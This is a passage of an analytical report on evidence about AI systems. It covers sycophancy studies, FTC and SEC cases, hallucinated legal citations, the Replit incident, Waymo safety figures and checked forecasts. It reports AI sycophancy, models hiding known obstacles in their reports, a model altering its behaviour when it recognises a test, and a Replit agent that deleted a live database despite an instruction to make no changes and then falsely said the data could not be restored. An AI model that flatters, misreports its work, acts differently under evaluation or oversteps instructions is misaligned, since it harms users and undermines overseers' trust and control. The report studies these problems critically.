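The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. If users tend to reward flattery, their ratings would have both taught the model to flatter and made the flattering model look better in the test.

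OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some said the updated model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for it. It released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

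Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. He is right about this update, but it is harder to know how much weight testers' doubts should have in general, because OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

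OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the model's training and safety testing, reports that the company graded replies for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, where a lower score means less sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons for longer 0.040. In an early test on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

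These figures show a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure, but not how common sycophancy was to begin with. A fall of 69 per cent could mean a drop from 10 per cent of replies to about 3, or from 1 per cent to about 0.3. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to score well with a grader. If OpenAI used the same grader for the test, some of the improvement may consist of habits that raise the score without making the model less sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues, using their own measure, found that GPT-5 still endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did.

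Some users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it friendlier with touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI reported "no rise in sycophancy" in internal tests but gave no figures. Retesting was sensible because training models for warmth had made them less accurate in the Oxford experiments.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations with people in distress. Such failures overlap with sycophancy but are not the same, since a reply can avoid flattery and still miss signs of a crisis.

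### One million conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives actual rates. The researchers took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and reduced it in two steps:

1. They filtered the sample for unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations.
2. A classifier (here, a language model that sorts conversations into categories) picked out those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It left out requests for facts or general opinions.

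This produced 37,657 conversations, about 6 per cent of those from unique users. The most common topics were health (27 per cent), careers (26 per cent), relationships (12 per cent) and money (11 per cent).

To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the conversations. The grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. One typical failure was agreeing that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side. Another was helping someone read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness.

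The grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations. The rate was 38 per cent for spirituality and 25 per cent for relationships. Anthropic focused on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total by these figures. The rate for all topics other than relationships was about 7 per cent.

Anthropic offers two reasons for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users pushed back against Claude in 21 per cent of these conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent for other topics. Across the study, sycophancy appeared in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without.

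Together, these figures explain very little of the gap between relationships and other topics, which is about 18 percentage points. If pushback raises the rate by 9 points and is 6 points more common in conversations about relationships, it should raise their overall rate by only about half a point. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in these conversations, most of the gap must come from something else. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of the story, which seems a better explanation.

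Pushback may not cause the whole difference between 18 and 9 per cent, because conversations with pushback are probably longer, so Claude has more chances to say something sycophantic. But laboratory tests, which control for length, show that many models abandon correct answers when a user objects.

The grader's mistakes could also greatly distort the reported rate, because most conversations contain no sycophancy. Suppose the true rate is 5 per cent, and the grader catches 80 per cent of sycophantic conversations but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would report a rate of almost 9 per cent, and more than half of the conversations it flagged would not be sycophantic. A grader that missed half of all sycophancy and flagged nothing wrongly would report 9 per cent when the true rate was 18. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of grades by hand, using conversations that users had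 agreed to share. The grader and the chatbot also came from the same company and may have had similar standards for what counts as too much praise.

### Continuing conversations that had gone wrong

Anthropic used these findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and used these patterns to create artificial conversations about relationships. The model being trained wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the principles Anthropic wrote for its models.

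The researchers then ran what they call a stress test. They took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave a new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling, and graded what it wrote next. Avoiding sycophancy is harder here than in a new conversation because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a model that has just praised a bad plan is likely to keep praising it.

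Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. Both new models also improved on guidance in general, although the new training conversations were only about relationships. In one case, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

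The halved rate applies only to the stress test, so sycophancy in ordinary relationship conversations did not necessarily fall from 25 to 12.5 per cent. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the new models. If some came from Opus 4.6, the test would over-represent that model's weaknesses, and a new model with different weaknesses would look better even if it was equally sycophantic overall. Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

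### How 9 per cent and 87 per cent can both be right

Other researchers have reported much higher rates than Anthropic's.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excessive agreement or praise | Ordinary requests for guidance | 9% |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Failure to challenge a claim that needed correcting | Messages from invented users | 14% if the user seemed open to disagreement, 34% if not |
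| Cheng and colleagues | Judging that the user was not at fault | Forum posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong | 51% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Explicit approval of the user's action, ignoring replies that took no side | Requests for advice | 87% |

The 87 per cent includes approval that users deserved. For example, someone who asks whether it was reasonable to leave a dangerous job should probably be told yes, and Anthropic's grader should not count that answer as sycophancy.

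The measured rate of sycophancy also depends on the mix of cases. A chatbot that wrongly sided with users in half of the cases where they were at fault, and never flattered anyone otherwise, would have a rate of 50 per cent on forum posts whose writers were all at fault. If users were at fault in 18 per cent of ordinary requests for guidance, its rate there would be 9 per cent. Many of those requests are about medication, debt or job offers and involve no quarrel.

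The two studies also covered different systems. Cheng and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5, while Anthropic studied only Claude in the spring of 2026. The gap between the two rates therefore can't show how much chatbots improved between the studies, or whether Claude is less sycophantic than other chatbots.

The higher rates are more useful for designing safeguards because they come from situations in which flattery is likely to do harm. Anthropic's figure is a better guide to what its users typically experience, but it covers only people who use Claude and gives someone who asks for advice every night the same weight as someone who asks once. The logs also don't record what people did with the advice. Only 22 per cent mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but others may have done so without telling Claude.

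### What is known about the newest models

Companies' recent reports contain less about sycophancy than OpenAI's promises might suggest. The safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has seven points, on matters such as hacking, resistance to misuse and whether the model stays within its authorised tasks. None mentions sycophancy, and neither do the headings of the chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI may still test for it before each release. It reported that Astra does better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18.

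*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers OpenAI's main safety findings on the November 2026 models. Sycophancy is again not among them. A related finding is that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions may mislead an employer as badly as flattery would, but the model may be hiding its own failures rather than agreeing with anyone.

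In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can also become too discouraging. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Sonnet 5 defers to users far more than Claude Opus 5 does, though it may still be better than the model it replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on user wellbeing broadly comparable to those of Opus 5, but wellbeing covers more than sycophancy.

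The best recent evidence on Google's models is Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of giving in to mistaken students on TrussTutor-Bench, an engineering test. That is a great improvement in handling factual questions with definite answers, but it is weak evidence of how Gemini responds to someone describing a quarrel with a partner.

This evidence doesn't support ranking the three companies, because they have not reported results on a common test. Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that readers generally should not compare scores from different system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change.

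Tests also become less informative when models can recognise them. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic had a model review transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2's safety tests, with access to Mythos 5.2's internal signals. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour, so nobody outside the company can correct the results for it.

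Logs largely avoid this problem because the people in them are asking about their own lives. But outsiders can mostly examine only what companies write about their models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, but did not test the models. Amsterdam officials dealt with a similar problem by running reporters' code on confidential welfare records. An AI company could likewise run independent researchers' sycophancy graders on a random sample of its conversations and release only the totals. Anthropic already has a tool for analysing conversations without exposing what individual users wrote.

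## Court, regulator and incident records

Outsiders normally see only what an AI company chooses to publish. Regulators, prosecutors and courts can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can rule on whether a particular claim was true.

Most cases end before a judge rules on the allegations. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. The company often settles without admitting or denying the allegations. A complaint is therefore one side's account, although anyone can check the parts that quote an advertisement.

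Cases also enter the record only if someone notices a problem and an agency thinks it worth pursuing. A business owner who pays $30,000 for useless software will notice and may complain. A job applicant rejected because of a faulty score rarely finds out. Predictive products often fail in ways that only outcome data can reveal. Legal records are therefore good evidence of how particular claims fail, but they can't show what share of AI products are snake oil.

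### What four companies promised

Under US law, a claim about a product's performance can be deceptive simply because the seller lacked adequate evidence when making it, even if nobody proves the claim false. The table compares what four companies advertised with what the FTC alleged.

| Product | Advertised claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, a legal chatbot | "The world's first robot lawyer" | The company had not tested most of its legal features and had no lawyers check them | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
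| Evolv Express, a security scanner | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items and cuts labour costs by 70% | It missed weapons and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Workado's AI-text detector | 98.3% accurate | At best 74.5% accurate on non-academic text | No accuracy claims without evidence |
| Air AI, a telephone agent | Does a full-time human agent's entire job | It often could not place calls or book appointments | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 is payable, and a ban on selling business opportunities |

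DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* describes a subscriber who wanted to sue someone for assault. The chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident, gave the same irrelevant reply to any further question and produced a half-page letter demanding money. The company also sold a tool that it said could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. Its website credited the *Los Angeles Times* with praise that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers.

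DoNotPay's failure to compare its letters with a lawyer's was central to the FTC's case. Nobody else had made that comparison either, and the FTC did not show that the letters were worse. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. Its spokesperson said the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers" out of millions and services it had long since dropped, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether the company had evidence for its advertising.

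Evolv had weapons scanners in more than 800 schools. In October 2022 someone brought a seven-inch knife past one of them and stabbed a student, according to the FTC. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. The FTC doesn't specify whether that is a percentage of alarms or of screenings. Hospitals face the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms when they choose the threshold for a sepsis alert. One missed knife disproves a claim to detect all weapons, but it can't show how often the scanners miss one, because nobody knows how many weapons people carried through them.

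Evolv's advertising also emphasized the difference between its product and a metal detector. According to Inside Global Tech, the FTC wrote in its complaint that "weapons detection" was "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanners detect only metal.

The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave a narrow right to cancel, which covered schools that had signed up between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded any school that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or bought extra ones after 45 days of use, probably because these customers had seen the product at work and did not have to rely on the advertising.

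### An accuracy figure from the wrong test

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado advertised its AI-text detector with a 98.3 per cent score that the underlying model had achieved on academic text. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold the detector as a $49-a-month service for checking marketing copy, including text from chatbots that the students had not used in training.

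The students had also tested their model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5 per cent, and it caught only 53.2 per cent of the AI writing. The FTC concluded that someone checking AI-written marketing copy would do "barely better than a coin toss".

In its announcement, the FTC then gave 53 per cent as the detector's accuracy on general text. This is wrong by the complaint's own definition, which counts correct verdicts on human writing too. If both figures come from the same test, and half the texts were human, the detector correctly cleared

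2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8 per cent

of the human writing. A coin toss would clear only half. The detector was much worse than advertised but also much better than the regulator's announcement suggested.

The detector would still be a poor basis for accusing a student. If 10 essays in a pile of 100 came from a chatbot, a detector with these figures would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about four of the 90 that students wrote themselves.

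Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's final order requires the company to keep evidence for any future accuracy claim, email eligible customers about the settlement and file yearly compliance reports.

### Selling the right to resell an agent

Air AI marketed its telephone agent partly as a way for customers to get rich. Customers paid $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of coaching and software, or up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the agent to other businesses. The company told them that one large client could earn them a million dollars a month, and promised refunds if they were dissatisfied.

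The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) describes a customer who spent months preparing an AI agent for a building company. The agent only had to answer questions about a few floor plans and arrange follow-up meetings. It read hidden parts of its script aloud, hung up moments after people answered, and invented answers to questions the script didn't cover. The customer decided he couldn't show it to the company.

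The complaint also quotes an August 2024 email in which one of the owners told customers waiting for refunds that the company was "completely out of cash". The FTC alleges that the company kept selling licences after that, and that customers lost about $19 million in all.

Air AI settled FTC charges on 24 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The FTC agreed to suspend most of the $18 million judgment because the defendants could not pay it. The $50,000 they must pay is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the alleged losses, so the ban on selling business opportunities matters more than the money. The case is weak evidence about current telephone agents, which use much better models, but it shows how a seller can use enthusiasm for a technology to sell an investment scheme.

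### Where FTC enforcement stands

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order that had banned the company behind Rytr, an AI writing tool, from offering a feature that generated detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. The White House's AI Action Plan, issued after the order, had directed the agency to review past orders and remove any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy describes the reversal as the FTC's first action under the plan.

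The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr, or that the company knew of such use. The tool could also help an honest customer draft a review. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the case and later became the agency's chairman, had argued that the same reasoning would condemn makers of pencils and printers.

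The reversal does little to protect companies that exaggerate. The FTC's concern about Rytr was that its product worked well enough to help people deceive others. Nobody had accused the company of overstating what the product could do. The FTC wrote in the same document that it would continue to pursue deceptive claims about AI, citing DoNotPay as an example. Ferguson had supported that case in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) read the Air AI complaint, filed a month after the Action Plan, as a sign that the agency did not see the plan as a barrier.

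In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

The agency has also proposed a much broader idea of deception. In July 2026, it published for comment a policy statement saying that developers risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with state AI laws, such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) explains the agency's reasoning that users expect the most accurate answer possible because companies market chatbots as helpful, so undisclosed steering towards another goal misleads them. He objects that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement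 or deceived consumer, and that it conflicts with constitutional protection for speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, also urge the agency to withdraw it because they argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

The missing advertisement is a serious weakness. In the Workado case, the FTC could compare a published number with a test result, but it cannot check a general promise to be helpful as precisely. Taken literally, the proposal might even cover a company that trains its chatbot to please users in ways that make it somewhat less accurate.

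### AI washing

AI washing means telling investors that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or when it uses far less than claimed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first such cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

Delphia advertised that it fed clients' data into an AI system that predicted which companies would do well. According to the SEC's order, the firm admitted to examiners in 2021 that it had not built the system, then continued to make similar claims. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim.

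In January 2025 the SEC brought a similar case against Presto Automation, a publicly traded company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that workers had to step in on the great majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. The SEC also sued him. Nate was supposed to complete purchases on any website with one tap, but prosecutors allege that its true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The indictment does not prove these allegations.

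A Nate customer might never have noticed whether software or a person handled an order, since the purchase would arrive either way. Investors had more reason to care, because software can handle a million orders for little more than it costs to handle a thousand, while a company that relies on people has to keep hiring them. The company's payroll and internal automation figures would have revealed the difference, but a demonstration of the app would not.

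### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers' use of chatbots has produced an unusually public record of errors, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check every citation. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material in filings. It contained about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by that November. He said the pace had risen from about two cases a week to two or three a day.

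He includes a case if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI, even alleged use, in more than a passing remark. The database therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody caught, that a lawyer withdrew before the judge commented, or that the judge ignored. It may also include a few errors that people made without AI.

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, is the best-documented early example. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart injured his knee. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. When the reply was too general, he asked for case law, then for specific rulings, then for more cases. Language models can invent plausible case names, and several of the cases ChatGPT gave him did not exist.

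Schwartz put the citations in a brief, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it without checking them. Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find the cases, and the judge ordered copies. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it had answered yes. Schwartz and LoDuca then filed text that ChatGPT had also written, presenting it as excerpts from the decisions.

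After a hearing with sworn testimony, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each real judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper. Much of the punishment was for standing by the citations after others had questioned them.

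Charlotin's database has grown rapidly, but more people may be using AI to write filings, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented citations. The growth therefore does not mean that chatbots invent cases more often than they used to. Measuring an error rate would require a random sample of filings, with every citation checked.

### Missing checks at Replit and in New York

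In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes. According to his posts at the time, it then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

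The agent's mistake did damage because no technical safeguard stopped it. Lemkin had banned changes only in his conversation with the agent, which still had permission to alter the live data. Replit did not automatically keep a separate copy of the data for development, and the software did not require a person to confirm the deletion. Programmers adopted such precautions long before AI because people also delete databases by mistake.

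The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated this explanation. It is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can invent a plausible excuse as easily as it can invent a plausible court case. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and blamed neither the agent nor the customer. He said that Replit was separating development databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin's large online following got him a quick answer that a less prominent customer might not have received.

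In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's technology, to answer business owners' questions about regulations. The Markup tested it in March 2024 and received answers stating that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city.

A few dozen questions from the city's own lawyers would probably have exposed these faults before the launch. After the report, the city left the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings that answers might be wrong. This left the checking to shopkeepers, who had turned to an official website because they did not know the law. An owner who followed the advice could have been fined, and the workers would have lost their tips. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut the chatbot down.

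Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal disagreed, holding that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but it puts the cost of the error on the airline, which could have tested the chatbot.

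### Waymo and the number of miles

Incident reports can make a system look dangerous just because many people use it. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

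To compare these cars with human drivers, researchers need a measure of exposure, which here means the distance driven:

crash rate = number of crashes / miles driven

Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

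Waymo analysed its own product, and the result depends on which human drivers its cars are compared with. Human crash rates vary with the city, the type of road and the time of day, and people don't report every minor crash to the police. But even if Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of two, its cars would still have had 64 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

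Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to support as firm a conclusion about deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three deaths over that distance. One more or one fewer would change the comparison greatly, and the national rate includes rural roads and freeways where Waymo has driven little.

If most of the 270 million miles were on city streets, Waymo's cars could have an excellent overall record and still handle a closed freeway badly. The construction incident provides almost no evidence about how often Waymo's cars crash, but regulators and engineers learned from it which situation to test next. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and kept its cars running on city streets.

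## Forecasts and dismissals checked against later results

A regulator can test a seller's claims about an existing product right away, but nobody can test a forecast until its date arrives, and by then most people have forgotten it. A forecast is easy to score if the speaker said what would happen, by when, and how to measure it. Dismissals of AI should be scored the same way.

### Radiologists, driverless cars and computer code

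| Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | AI will do radiologists' work better than they do | 2021, or 2026 at most | Missed in 2021, and hospitals still want more radiologists |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
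| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Missed, but later true of some software |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI might write essentially all code | March 2026 | Too hedged to score |

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that his forecast was "completely obvious" and that people should stop training radiologists (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. By May of that year, the Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business.

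Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was clearly bad, because training a radiologist takes about ten years from the start of medical school, and hospitals that had followed it would now be short of radiologists. Pay and staff numbers are weaker evidence about the prediction. Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so they could stay busy even if software read every scan better than they did. Testing the prediction would require giving radiologists and software the same scans.

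In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Being right about the direction deserves little credit, because a forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong.

Musk expected a software update to turn customers' cars into robotaxis. Tesla first offered robotaxi rides to the public in June 2025, in Austin, with a small number of cars and an employee in each. Waymo's driverless cars, which use different sensors and detailed maps, already carry passengers every day, so it was also wrong to conclude from Musk's missed dates that driverless cars would never work.

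Fore (2025) reports in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* that Amodei's forecast covered "all the code produced". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested a more lenient version that covered only Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the forecast, the Redwood author doubted that even this version was true. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F, but this is poor evidence because Claude has no count of the world's code.

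By 2026 Claude had written about 90 per cent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Amodei's forecast therefore came true, though late, for at least one product, made by a company with strong reasons to use AI heavily. The forecast is harder to judge for code in general, partly because Amodei did not say how to measure AI's share. Counting lines would be a poor measure of how much of the work AI did, as METR's first trial suggests.

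In his second forecast, Amodei said AI "might" be writing essentially all code within twelve months, according to Redwood Research, but a photo caption in Fore's article changed "might" to "will".

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, one of the best-known sceptical papers. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

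One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The models had to list every move, and the team analysed 25 attempts by each model for each number of disks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell almost to zero. Near that point their written reasoning also began to get shorter, though they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

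Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a serious mistake in the Apple team's use of another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had tested such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed the error and found that models could solve very large versions when a solution existed. The Apple team later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs.

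Lawsen's explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results is less convincing. He argues that the models reached the limit on answer length, or stopped because they expected to reach it. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens a move, a 64,000-token answer can hold the solution for up to 12 disks. But most models failed before 9 disks, and a solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens and concluded that length was not the main problem, because no answer was cut short.

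Small slips could explain part of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of a perfect solution is

*p*^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 77 per cent with 8 disks, 36 per cent with 10 and under 2 per cent with 12. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for why Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

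Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program also appears in many textbooks, so the models may have memorized it. Lawsen's reply, which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, also had mistakes, including an overestimate in an early version of how much text the models had to write.

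The Apple team was right that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out hundreds of steps without tools. Their broader suggestion of a fundamental barrier looks much less plausible now that AI has proved major theorems. The systems that find such proofs can often run programs and check their work, so a current model might still make mistakes when listing a thousand moves without tools, though a user who needed the moves would have it write a program to generate them.

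### Do 95 per cent of company AI projects fail?

*The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's Project NANDA published in the summer of 2025, claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many news stories reported this figure as a failure rate for company AI pilots.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly described AI projects. Neither conference attendees nor publicised projects are a random sample of managers or projects in general. If the figure came from the 52 organisations, the successful 5 per cent would be two or three of them. Even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 16 per cent.

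The report's headline figure of 95 per cent includes organisations that never tried an AI tool built for a specific task. The report found that 60 per cent of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into regular use, so one in four of those that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. By contrast, nearly 40 per cent of organisations reported deploying general chatbots.

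"No return" is also too strong for projects whose return nobody had measured. The researchers looked for a measurable effect on profit soon after the pilot, and few companies track that effect for any software. They had an interest in the conclusion, since Project NANDA develops technology for AI agents and the report recommended agents that learn from use as the remedy.

None of this shows that most pilots succeed. Many companies probably did buy AI tools that brought them no benefit. Finding the failure rate would require a random sample of pilots, an agreed measure of return and a comparison with other new software, which also often disappoints buyers.

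### From old papers to new proofs

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved, where "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

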